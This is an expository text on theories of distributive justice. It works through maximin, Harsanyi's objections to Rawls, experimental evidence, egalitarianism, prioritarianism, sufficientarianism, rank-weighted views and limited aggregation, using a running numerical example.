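The general form of this rule is maximin, which picks the outcome whose worst-off person fares best. The lowest entries in P, Q and R are 1, 9 and 16, so maximin picks R, which came last on the total rule. Rawls meant his principle for the primary goods of social groups, so this example shows how maximin works rather than what he would say about three people's welfare. Maximin ranks R equal to an outcome in which all three people have 16, even though two of them have 9 more in R. Leximin ranks R higher, because when the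 worst-off people are equal it compares the next worst-off, and so on upwards. Neither rule limits how much other people may have to give up to help the worst-off person. Both rank three people at 17 above two people at 1,000 and one at 16.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) first criticizes maximin as a way of making decisions. In his example, a person in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Because the plane might crash, maximin forbids taking the better job, however small the risk. Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Someone who chooses between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses shows which result they consider at least as likely as the other. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were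 certain or nearly certain.

We can work out how pessimistic a person would have to be to choose R. Suppose they maximize expected utility, treat the entries in the table as utilities, and think they are equally likely to be the first or the second person. Let *p* be the chance that they are the third. Then the expected utility is 25 − 9*p* for R, 42.5 − 33.5*p* for Q and 52 − 51*p* for P. R has the highest expected utility only if *p* is above about 0.71, whereas *p* would be a third if they had an equal chance of being each person.

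In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he offered reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons succeed, the Chicago case is no objection to the standard. But the original position then supports the standard only if the parties have a reason other than the rule to care so much about the worst position.

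Harsanyi also gave counterexamples to the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle, as Harsanyi applied it, gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another case, a society can spend its surplus either on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional ability and a consuming interest in it, or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who would gain very little. The principle again favours the smaller benefit, and would do so no matter how many people had to give up something important.

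Rawls defended priority for the worst off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. He thought we would violate it if we put one person's interests ahead of another's because satisfying them would produce more welfare. Harsanyi thought this stretched the principle, since the patient who goes without the antibiotic had no prior right to it, and nobody has used his body or abilities for someone else's benefit. If denying him the antibiotic did treat him merely as a means, then letting the other patient die to give him a few extra months would surely be a worse violation.

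Rawls replied to the examples themselves by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat patients or universities how to treat students. Harsanyi said that we can easily make the cases bigger. For example, a country must decide whether its medical system should favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, a choice that may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked what number of people could possibly mark the point at which one set of moral principles replaces another.

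The question about numbers seems to miss Rawls's point, since he limited his theory to a society's basic institutions, whatever their size, and warned that its principles might not suit anything else. The medical system is harder to exclude on those grounds. Rawls could say that the difference principle identifies the worst off by their income, wealth and similar goods, and that having cancer does not put a person in that group. That reply answers the example but leaves the principle open to Sen's objection that, by considering only primary goods, it gives a disabled person nothing extra for being disabled. Sen made the same complaint about utilitarianism.

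Harsanyi's example about saving for the future does concern basic institutions. If technology will make later generations richer, anything we save for them moves resources from poorer people to richer ones, so the difference principle would require no net saving. Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, though they otherwise care only about their own interests. Harsanyi called this assumption ad hoc. He admitted that utilitarians have the opposite problem of requiring too much saving. The economist Frank Ramsey had shown in 1928 that maximizing welfare over time could require saving more than half of national income. Harsanyi thought more realistic assumptions about what future people gain from wealth would lower that figure.

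Harsanyi's examples are strong evidence against always giving the worst off absolute priority. They are weaker evidence against giving the worst off any priority, because one could give their gains extra weight and still treat the patient who would recover.

### What people choose in experiments

Harsanyi and Rawls each reasoned about what people would choose if they did not know their own position, and reached different answers. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested what real groups would choose. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) then drew on 98 experiments with students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

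In the basic design, groups of five students read about four rules for choosing between income distributions: the highest minimum income, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed floor, or the highest average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. Everyone had to pass a test on these rules. Each student then made four practice choices alone, drew a slip that assigned them to an income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. In one practice round, a student who drew the lowest class would get $1.30 under the highest minimum and 60 cents under the highest average.

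The group then spent about 25 minutes, on average, discussing which principle to adopt, and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters used their principle to select a distribution and assigned the students to income classes at random. Otherwise, the experimenters selected a distribution at random. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also ran versions with more extreme incomes, with losses from a $40 credit, and with no mention of justice. Some groups could decide by majority.

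Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average with no floor, and only one chose the highest minimum. Where the rules required unanimity, the only groups that failed to reach it were seven in Poland, which had to vote after five minutes. The students worried about people starving, but many also thought too high a floor would discourage work. Several said they did not want a limit on their earnings.

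In our table, a floor of 1 would select P. A floor of 5 would rule out P and select Q, because Q has a higher average than R. A floor of 10 would select R. So the most popular principle can select the same option as either the total rule or maximin, depending on where we set the floor.

Later experiments have also found little support for maximin. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, cite two in which 13.7 and 9 per cent of participants followed the difference principle. They suspected that the stakes were too low, because losing a few dollars in a laboratory matters far less than losing an education. In their own experiment, participants chose how to divide money within a pair before knowing which of the two they would be. The options ran from 240 units for one and nothing for the other to 80 each. Afterwards, both did a paid task in which they moved sliders to exact positions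 on a screen. In one version, only those who had received at least 75 units could see the slider's position as a number, which made the task much easier. The equal split was the only option that gave both people this help, and a clear majority chose it.

This result fits Rawls's idea that people will protect themselves against losing something they need, but it fits Harsanyi's view equally well. Each completed slider paid 30 units, so anyone who expected to complete at least three more with the number visible would also earn more on average by choosing the equal split. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether participants were following maximin or maximizing their expected earnings.

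The experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer leave a similar doubt about Harsanyi, because their students chose between average incomes, while Harsanyi cared about average utility. If extra money does more for the poor than for the rich, a utilitarian has good reason to support an income floor, even one that lowers the average income. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, thought Rawls's arguments really supported this kind of insurance. We insure our houses because a fire would be a disaster, but we don't give up every large gain to make the worst outcome slightly better.

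The students also did not face the choice that Rawls described. They knew their own characters and political opinions, they were choosing incomes for an afternoon rather than a life, and they knew that a random draw would decide their place. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that self-knowledge does not matter as long as people can't tell how it will affect their pay. Not knowing this removes one source of bias, but a student who already believes in low taxes can still bring that belief into the discussion.

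Even a perfect experiment would show only what people choose. Rawls argued about what they would rationally choose under fair conditions, and a majority can reason badly. Still, he wanted a division of advantages that would win everyone's willing cooperation, so if hardly anyone picks the difference principle after thinking it over, that counts against it. In the 1990s, Rawls accepted that a guaranteed minimum combined with pursuing greater general welfare was one reasonable alternative to the difference principle, though he still preferred his own. The experiments give little guidance on how high that minimum should be. The groups that chose a floor set it at an average of between $10,000 and $11,500 a year at each of the three North American universities, and at nearly $20,000 in Warsaw.

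## Giving extra weight to equality or to the worse off

Other critics of utilitarianism still add up gains and losses but also consider who receives them. Egalitarians, in the sense used here, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, and they weigh this against the amount of welfare. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Parfit (1995) argued in *Equality or Priority?* that philosophers had often failed to distinguish these two views.

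Parfit began with an example of Nagel's. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child would be at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child would be at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb, so the healthy child has more to gain from the choice. Nagel thought there was an egalitarian reason to choose the city, though perhaps not a decisive one. That reason could be that the children would be less unequal in the city, or just that the disabled child is badly off, which would be true even of an only child with the same disability.

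### Inequality as bad in itself

Inequality often has bad effects, such as envy or the power some people gain over others, and a utilitarian will count the welfare lost through them. To separate these effects from inequality itself, Parfit imagined a world whose two halves don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 200. In another, everyone has 140. The first version has higher average welfare, and its inequality causes no envy or domination. Someone who still thinks it is worse because of the inequality must think inequality is bad in itself.

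In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin holds that inequality is bad because it is unfair, when people neither deserve nor choose it. He also holds that equality is only one of the things that matter, so an egalitarian need not prefer equal misery to unequal happiness.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher offers a simple formula for combining the two values, which Nebel and Stefánsson discuss in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*. It takes average welfare and subtracts half the standard deviation, which measures how far people's levels spread around the average. In our table, P scores 12.0, Q 23.0 and R 19.9, so Q comes first.

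This formula sometimes penalizes inequality more than most egalitarians would like. Suppose ten people are at 10, and one of them rises to 20 without affecting the others. The average rises from 10 to 11, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 3, so the score falls from 10 to 9.5. Most egalitarians would say the change makes things worse in one respect, because it creates inequality, but better overall.

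Many people find even that milder claim absurd. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Suppose the first two people in R fall from 25 to 16. All three are now equal, but two have each lost 9 and nobody has gained. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. In a more extreme version, half the population is blind and we could produce equality by blinding everyone else. An egalitarian can say that this would be wrong and much worse overall, but the objection is that it would not be better in any respect.

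Parfit quotes Temkin as saying that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everybody is. But Temkin doesn't want to blind anyone, because "Equality is not all that matters."

Temkin thinks the objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse in some respect for someone. In one of his two counterexamples, a generation can either use up its resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people, with better lives. Using up the resources is worse for nobody, because the parents are better off and the children they have now would otherwise never exist. Yet most people think it is the worse policy.

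A defender of the Slogan might restrict it to cases in which the same people exist either way, so Temkin adds a case about two possible afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than sinners, in proportion to how they lived. In the second, sinners fare better than saints, though nobody is worse off than in the first. Anyone who thinks something is wrong with the second afterlife has to reject the Slogan. A defender could reply that injustice is always bad for someone, whatever else happens to them. But an egalitarian could then say the same about unfair inequality, and levelling down would be better for someone.

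The afterlife case seems a good counterexample to the Slogan for people who believe in desert. But a person could believe that desert matters in this impersonal way and equality does not, so giving up the Slogan doesn't commit anyone to Temkin's view of the blinding case. Without the Slogan, a critic of that view can't settle the matter by asking who would be better off and has to rely on a judgement about equality itself.

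Parfit also described a kind of egalitarian who avoids the objection. On this view, inequality is unjust when somebody has wrongly produced it or failed to correct it, but it is not bad in itself, so levelling down needn't be good in any way. However, such an egalitarian cannot object to the inequality in the world divided by an ocean. The view may also face a problem in more ordinary cases. Suppose we are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly among us. If the only reason for equal shares was to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to share the goods out again, because favouritism did not cause the uneven shares.

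### Priority for the worse off

Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He set aside whether this means worse off over a whole life or at a particular time. Priority depends on a person's absolute level of welfare, which Parfit compared to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and this would be just as true if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a person at welfare level 10 has a strong claim to help whether or not anyone else is at 100.

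The usual formula replaces each person's welfare *w* with a number *f*(*w*) and adds up the results:

value of an outcome = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)

The function *f* always rises with welfare, but each further unit adds less value than the one before, which makes *f* strictly concave. One example is the square root, which we used for Harsanyi's cautious observer. With the square root, Q ranks first at 7 + 6 + 3 = 16, followed by R at 14 and P at 13, whereas P ranks first under the total rule and R ranks first under maximin.

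Prioritarians defend the formula directly, as a claim about what matters. The utilitarian argument for helping the poor is that an extra dollar usually adds less welfare for a rich person. The Priority View adds that an extra unit of welfare also matters less when it goes to someone who already has more welfare. The claim about dollars is an empirical generalization with exceptions, such as Sen's disabled person, but Parfit held that the moral claim about welfare has none.

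Levelling down lowers the sum, since *f* falls whenever somebody's welfare does. But some philosophers think that prioritarians still face the same objection as egalitarians. *Prioritarianism* (Weber 2014) discusses Ingmar Persson's argument that levelling down removes the benefits with the least moral value, and so raises the average moral value of those that remain. Weber replies that prioritarians don't care about this average, so it isn't a problem for their view if levelling down raises it.

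The reply depends on getting the formula right. Weber points out that Parfit's wording also fits a rule that multiplies a person's whole gain or loss by a weight based on their starting level. Suppose the weight is one divided by the cube of the starting level, and three people are at 11, 10 and 10. Moving to 10, 9 and 20 counts as an improvement, because the third person's gain of 10 outweighs the other two people's losses of 1 each. Moving from there to 10, 10 and 10 also counts as an improvement, because the second person's gain of 1 from level 9 slightly outweighs the third person's loss of 10 from level 20. But the first person now has less than at the start, and nobody has more. Adding up *f*(*w*) avoids this result because it values each unit of welfare at the level where it falls.

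### How much priority

The best-known prioritarian rules belong to a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. A number δ sets the degree of priority, with 0 giving the total rule:

| δ | Function added up | P | Q | R | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *w* | 105 | 94 | 66 | P |
| ½ | √*w* | 13 | 16 | 14 | Q |
| 1 | natural logarithm of *w* | 5.99 | 9.67 | 9.21 | Q |
| 2 | −1/*w* | −1.26 | −0.159 | −0.143 | R |

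P ranks first until δ reaches about 0.14, and Q then ranks first until about 1.6, when R overtakes it. As δ rises further, the rule gets closer to leximin. Suppose a person at 16 loses one unit and a person at 25 gains. With the square root, the gain must be about 1.3 units to make up for the loss, and with a δ of 2 it must be about 2.9. With a δ of 5, no gain to the second person is large enough. Gains to two people at 25 could still be enough, but under leximin no number of people's gains could outweigh the loss.

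Adding the logarithms of people's welfare levels, as in the logarithm row, ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the levels together. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used such a product in his theory of bargaining. It is 400 for P, 15,876 for Q and 10,000 for R. Under this rule, doubling one person's welfare exactly makes up for halving another's.

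Unlike the total rule, the product rule gives the same ranking whatever units are used for each person's welfare. Measuring the third person's welfare in units a tenth as large multiplies all three products by ten without changing their order. But the product rule depends on where zero is set. Adding 1,000 to the first person's entry in every row did not change the ranking under the total rule, but it changes the products to 4,400, 339,876 and 410,000, which puts R first. The product rule also fails for lives with welfare below zero, since two negative numbers have a positive product.

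Parfit said that the Priority View doesn't tell us how much priority to give, so we have to use our judgement. But a judgement about one case limits what we can say about others. For Nagel's two children, the suburb scores higher than the city under both the square root (8 to about 7.6) and the product (225 to 200). In Atkinson's family of rules, the city scores higher only if δ is above about 1.9. A parent who uses one of these rules and chooses the city must therefore also choose R over Q.

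### Having enough

Another response, sufficientarianism, is that the worse off have a special claim only until they have enough. Frankfurt argued in the 1980s that it doesn't matter morally whether people have equal amounts of money, as long as each has enough. Roger Crisp later proposed a version in which only people below a threshold of welfare get priority, and they get more of it the worse off they are.

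Suppose the threshold for having enough is 10. P leaves two people below it, Q leaves one and R leaves none. R therefore comes first if we want as few people as possible below the threshold, or if those below it have absolute priority. Milder priority can lead to a different choice. Nebel and Stefánsson describe a sufficientarian function that is concave up to the threshold and a straight line above it. One such function is 2√(10*w*) up to 10 and *w* + 10 above 10. This gives scores of about 129 for P, 124 for Q and 96 for R, so P comes first, as it did on the total rule. The first person's extra welfare in P counts in full, and the priority given to the other two is too small to outweigh it.

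The obvious objection is that if the aim is to get as many people as possible to a threshold of 10, moving someone from 9 to 10 is a success, while moving someone from 1 to 9 achieves nothing. Crisp's version avoids this by valuing every gain below the threshold. But if people below it have absolute priority, a small gain for someone at 9.9 comes before a far larger gain for someone at 10.1, whose life is hardly any better. Above the threshold, distribution doesn't matter, so taking 14 from a person at 25 is an improvement if someone at 100 gains 15 as a result.

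A threshold is easier to defend when it marks a real change, such as no longer being hungry. Such a change is harder to identify in welfare as a whole. Smoothing the function removes the sudden change at the threshold, but it can also remove most of the protection, as the scores for P show.

### Small trade-offs and large ones

Prioritarians hope to give the worst off a reasonable amount of extra weight without giving them absolute priority. Nebel and Stefánsson adapt a result about risk aversion from the economist Matthew Rabin to argue that this is harder than it looks.

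Suppose Bob's welfare is 50 and Ann's is 49.1. We can raise Ann's by 0.9, to 50, or Bob's by 1, to 51. Helping Bob adds only 0.1 more welfare, so helping Ann, who is worse off, seems reasonable. But if we would make the same choice whatever level Bob started from, we must also refuse to let Ann fall 8 units below Bob's starting level, no matter how much Bob would gain.

To see why, take the last unit below Bob's level, from 49 to 50, and say that it has a moral value of 1.

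1. We prefer 50 and 50 to 49.1 and 51. So the unit from 50 to 51 must be worth less than the 0.9 of a unit from 49.1 to 50.
2. Because *f* is concave, the stretch from 49.1 to 50 is worth at most 0.9 of the whole unit from 49 to 50. So the unit from 50 to 51 is worth less than 0.9.
3. The same reasoning applies at every level, so each unit is worth less than nine-tenths of the one below it. The units above 50 are worth less than 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. However many there are, they add up to less than 9.
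4. Going down from 50, each unit is worth more than ten-ninths of the one above it. The eight units from 42 to 50 together are therefore worth more than 11.9.

No gain to Bob, however large, can therefore make up for leaving Ann at 42. The same holds for larger groups, so we would have to prefer everyone at 50 to half the population at 42 and the other half at a billion. If a unit is a year of very happy life, this means giving up almost a billion such years for each person in one half to spare each person in the other half the loss of eight.

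A prioritarian could reply that people who are already very well off don't need priority, so we shouldn't make the small choice in Ann's favour at every level. This makes the results less extreme, but not modest. If we favour Ann only when Bob starts at 100 or below, we must still prefer everyone at 75 to half at 55 and half at 977. Atkinson's rules don't allow this reply, because they depend only on ratios of welfare, so a choice at one level settles proportional choices at all the others. Under these rules, preferring 50 and 50 to 49.1 and 51 requires a δ above 5.5, and with δ that high, no gain to Bob could justify Ann's fall to 42.

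The prioritarian can instead let Bob have his extra unit. The square root does so unless both people would otherwise be below about 4.5, and it still ranks Q above P. This seems the best reply, since few people can have firm views about a tenth of a unit of welfare. But the difficulty remains, because larger and more familiar trade-offs have similar consequences. A parent who chooses the city on the figures above needs a δ of about 1.9. If two people are at 50, that much priority implies that no gain to one of them could justify letting the other fall to 22.

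### Weighting people by rank

The result for Ann and Bob assumes that the value of a person's welfare depends only on that person's own level. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak drops this assumption and weights each person's welfare according to their rank. In one of her three-person examples, the worst-off person's welfare counts five times, the middle person's three times and the best-off person's once. With those weights, Q again comes first with 45 + 108 + 49 = 202, followed by R with 80 + 75 + 25 = 180 and P with 5 + 12 + 100 = 117.

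On this view, the relative weight of two people's interests can depend on the welfare of a third person whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose Ann is at 10 and Bob at 20, and we can give 1 unit to Ann or 2 to Bob. If Cecil is at 30, Ann's unit counts for 5 and Bob's two count for 6, so we should help Bob. If Cecil is at 15, Bob is the best off and his two units count for only 2, so we should help Ann. Ordinary prioritarians find this strange, since nothing has changed for Ann or Bob. It also conflicts with the main premise of the Fleming theorem that Harsanyi used, under which an unaffected person's welfare can't matter to the choice.

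Rules of this kind are usually called egalitarian because we can rewrite them as a total minus a penalty for inequality. Buchak accepts the same ranking but gives a different reason for it. She compares a society to a chain, whose strength depends most on its weakest link. This doesn't imply that differences between links are bad in themselves. Similarly, Buchak thinks a society's goodness depends more on the welfare of its worse-off members, but she doesn't count inequality as bad in itself. Since every weight is positive, lowering anyone's welfare always lowers the score.

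Her case against ordinary prioritarianism begins with Ann, who is alone in the world. Rising from 100 to 200 is by definition as good for Ann as rising from 200 to 300, yet the Priority View gives a stranger more reason to help her with the first rise than with the second. Rank weights avoid this because a lone person's welfare counts at full value. Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a related objection about risk, and Parfit replied in *Another defence of the priority view* (2012).

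Buchak also returns to the measurement problem that divided Sen and Harsanyi. If two moderately happy lives are better than one very happy life and one unhappy one, this could be because the very happy life contains less extra welfare than we assumed, or because extra welfare matters less at that level. We can't tell which from the ranking alone. Most prioritarian rules need a fixed zero. If we add 1,000 to every entry in the table, the square root narrowly favours P instead of Q, while rank weights leave the order unchanged.

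These are real advantages, but the comparison with a chain does little to justify the weights. A chain's weakest link matters so much because the chain breaks there. Buchak says that the goodness of a society is conceptually connected to the welfare of its worse-off members, but a utilitarian can deny this.

Rank weights also avoid the result about Ann and Bob. To refuse Bob's extra unit, we only have to give the worse-off of two people slightly more than ten-ninths of the better-off person's weight. With weights close to that, a gain to Bob of about 9 makes up for Ann's loss of 8.

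The problem recurs in larger populations. Nebel and Stefánsson consider 10,000 people ranked by welfare and suppose that, for each pair of neighbours, there is some situation in which we would refuse to take 0.9 units from the lower one to give 1 to the higher. Each person's weight must then be less than nine-tenths of the weight of the person just below, so someone 100 places up the ranking has less than 0.003% of the weight of the person at the start. As a result, we must prefer that everyone be equal rather than let half the people lose 2 units each while the other half each gain a 230-digit number of units. If we refuse the small trade-off only among the worst-off tenth, we must still refuse to let each of them lose 2 units so that everyone else can gain a 44-digit number of units each.

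An egalitarian could answer that such vast inequality is bad enough to outweigh the gains. But under these same rules, giving everyone in the upper half that enormous gain would be an improvement if nobody else lost anything, and it is hard to see why a loss of 2 units for the others should make the change worse overall. Buchak's weights of 5, 3 and 1 suggest a milder sequence that continues through the odd numbers in larger groups and avoids the extreme result. However, this sequence rules out the small trade-off only among the ten best-off people, and it would be odd for an egalitarian's concern to be greatest there.

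Some egalitarians might prefer a formula that depends on the whole distribution of welfare, like Rescher's. It has a similar problem if it subtracts enough of the standard deviation. Suppose two people are at the same level and two others are 100 units higher. If the formula has us refuse to take 0.99 from one of the lower pair to give the other 1, we must also refuse to let two of four equal people gain a million units each when the other two would lose 1 each.

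### What utilitarians can take from this

Utilitarians avoid all these results because they accept the small trade-off and let Bob have his extra unit. Nebel and Stefánsson count this as some indirect support for utilitarianism. They would prefer a new theory that matches our judgements about both small and large trade-offs, but are pessimistic about finding one. If it is unreasonable to give up a tenth of a unit of total welfare for equality, they would bet on utilitarianism.

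The same mathematics poses a problem for a utilitarian who explains every objection to unequal wealth by the diminishing benefit of money. Suppose that, at every level of wealth up to $100,000, this utilitarian would rather keep Ann and Bob equally wealthy than give Ann another $1,000 and take $500 from Bob, and that the only reason is how much welfare the money produces. Then it must be better for both to have $75,000 than for Bob to have $67,000 and Ann $17 trillion, which means that losing $8,000 would lower Bob's welfare by more than rising to $17 trillion would increase Ann's.

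A utilitarian can avoid this by assuming that the benefit of money falls more slowly. On the logarithmic curve we used for transfers from rich to poor, taking $500 from one person to give another $1,000 reduces total welfare only if both start with less than $1,000. The curve still supports transfers from rich to poor, but if two people both have $75,000, taking $500 from one to give the other $1,000 raises total welfare. A utilitarian could then object only because of envy, resentment or some other effect of the inequality.

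## Refusing to let many small benefits outweigh one large loss

Giving extra weight to the worse off makes it harder for small benefits to outweigh a large loss, but they usually still can if enough people receive them. Some critics of utilitarianism think we should compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them together.

### Taurek's coin

The philosopher John Taurek took this idea furthest in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). In his example, David needs our whole supply of a life-saving drug to survive, and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek said he would toss a coin.

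One of Taurek's arguments starts from what people may do for themselves. In the version summarized in *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978), we can save either X's life or Y's arm. Taurek held that Y could permissibly save his own arm, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. It follows that we have no duty to save X's life rather than Y's arm. Parfit asked whether some difference between us and Y could block this conclusion. An obvious one seems to be that the arm belongs to Y. People may give their own bodies some extra weight, but a stranger has no such reason to favour Y.

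Taurek also denied that five deaths are worse in themselves than one. Each death is terrible for the person who dies, but nobody suffers all five. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, explains that Taurek would toss a coin because he thinks we treat people with equal concern and respect only if each has an equal and positive chance of being saved. Tossing a coin saves three people on average instead of five, but always saving the greater number would give David no chance.

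*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. On his view, saving David is neither better nor worse than saving only Ruth, who is one of the five. Saving all five is better than saving only Ruth, since four more people live and nobody loses. Yet on his view, saving all five is still neither better nor worse than saving David. Taurek can avoid a contradiction by denying that "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good". Two careers, for example, can be so different that a small pay rise in one doesn't settle which is better. It is believable that a small addition would leave the comparison unsettled, but much less believable that a million extra lives would.

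In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor denies that we have to choose between caring about numbers and valuing equal chances. T. M. Scanlon wanted to justify saving the five by comparing individuals' claims without adding them together. If one stranger's life is at stake on each side, their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and we still toss a coin, we act as if that person were not there, and so give their claim less force than the others. A critic can answer that the second person breaks the tie only if we combine their claim with the claim of the other person on that side, which looks like the adding Scanlon wanted to avoid.

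### Jones and the football viewers

In Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that very many people are enjoying. Most people think we should help Jones, however many people are watching. If the pain lowers his welfare by 50 units and the interruption would lower each viewer's by a tenth of a unit, a utilitarian must leave him there once the audience exceeds 500.

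Scanlon thought that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In judging whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we may consider only what it means for a single person. Parfit (2003) discusses this condition as the "Individualist Restriction" in *Justifiability to each person*. Each viewer can complain about missing some of the match, but Jones can complain about an hour of severe pain, which is a far stronger objection. A larger audience adds more weak complaints but doesn't make any of them stronger, because no single viewer bears the whole audience's loss. The demand to justify an act to each person therefore prevents the viewers' losses from being added together to outweigh Jones's pain.

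But if we only compare one person's complaint with another's, we must also save one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis. Many people who would help Jones find that unacceptable.

### Counting only relevant claims

Limited aggregation is the view that smaller claims may be added together to outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. Frances Kamm defended a version in the 1990s. Suppose we can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thought the sore throat should not affect whom we save. Scanlon also thought that lesser harms could count against a greater one if they were serious enough to be relevant to it.

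Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, set out a procedure called Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim competing against it, and discard it if it is too weak to be relevant.
3. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims on each side, and choose the side with the larger sum.

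For example, we can assign claims made-up strengths and count a claim as relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor.

| What the person would avoid | Strength of claim | Relevant against a death? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 | Yes |
| Paralysis | 50 | Yes |
| Losing a leg | 21 | Yes |
| Losing a finger | 6 | No |

In this example, death counts as a loss of 100, paralysis as 50 and losing a finger as 6. If we can save one person from death or three from paralysis, we add up the claims on each side and should prevent the paralysis, by 150 to 100. If only one person faced paralysis, we should save the life, so the choice depends on how many people face paralysis. If we can save one person from death or a million people from losing a finger, we discard the million claims and save the life, although simple addition would have favoured the fingers by 6,000,000 to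 100.

The procedure needs some reason for discarding claims. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes that we imagine a person choosing between their own claim and the strongest competing one. We can sympathize with someone who saves themselves from paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who saves their own finger instead. This resembles Taurek's argument about Y's arm, except that Voorhoeve uses what people may do for themselves to decide which claims to count. This gives a reason for the threshold, though people will disagree about when they can sympathize.

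### A year for one person or a minute for everyone else

Parfit attacked the idea that some benefits are too small to count. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes the passage in which he rejects as false the plausible-seeming claim that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. Suppose a community has 1,051,201 members, and we face this choice once for each of them. If we always choose the minutes, everyone gains one minute from each of the other 1,051,200 members' turns, which adds up to two years. Always choosing the year would give everyone only one year, leaving them all worse off.

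This doesn't show that choosing the year is wrong when the choice arises only once. Parfit thought that a principle we should follow in single cases but not in repeated ones could only be a rule of thumb. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* adds that giving everyone a minute is worth as much the millionth time as the first. If the series of minutes is more worthwhile than the series of years, then each choice of minutes must be more worthwhile than choosing the year. The minutes have to be added to an ordinary part of life, since a few more on a deathbed might be worth very little.

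A defender of limited aggregation can reject the step from the series to the single choice. Over the whole series, each person gains two years instead of one, so comparing people one at a time also favours giving everyone the extra minutes. In the single choice, one person loses a year while nobody else has more than a minute at stake. We can value each choice separately and add up the results only if it doesn't matter whether the losses are spread out or fall on one person, which is the point in dispute. Parfit's argument works better against a general policy of ignoring small benefits, because a health service that followed one might leave all its patients worse off over their lifetimes.

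### From one death to many headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that if "worse than" is transitive, anyone who accepts some ordinary trade-offs must also accept that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. He starts from the claim that enough mild headaches, spread across many people, are worse than one sprained ankle. Enough sprained ankles are in turn worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilations so bad that enough of them are worse than a death.

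With the strengths in the table, the chain needs only three steps. Three cases of paralysis outweigh a death, by 150 to 100. Eight lost legs outweigh three cases of paralysis, by 168 to 150, and 29 lost fingers outweigh eight lost legs, by 174 to 168. In each step, the smaller claims are relevant to the larger ones. If outweighing were transitive, 29 lost fingers would outweigh a death, but under limited aggregation even a million lost fingers do not.

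One way to resist the argument is to deny one of its steps, but this means accepting that some misfortune is worse than any number of slightly lesser ones. Norcross doubts that anyone could seriously think one death worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. A more technical reply is that small steps need not lead all the way to death. If death has a severity of one, and severity rises from a half to three-quarters, then to seven-eighths and so on, it never reaches death. That would be a good reply if Norcross relied only on the claim that there is always a slightly worse misfortune that enough lesser ones could outweigh, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the three steps above.

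The other way to resist is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Norcross illustrates the problem with a runaway trolley whose three cars will each go down a different track unless the driver sends them all down the same one. One track leads to a single death, another to a million broken legs and the last to ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches and the headaches better than the death, then each choice is worse than one of the others, so the driver has no best option.

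Limited aggregation leads to a similar cycle. With our numbers, we should save five legs rather than one life, 20 fingers rather than five legs, and one life rather than 20 fingers. If all three groups need help at once, we set the fingers aside because someone's life is at stake, and we save the legs. The presence of a person we do not save has therefore changed our choice between the legs and the fingers. Voorhoeve and Kamm explain this by arguing that letting someone die to save fingers would disrespect that person, but letting them die to save enough legs would not.

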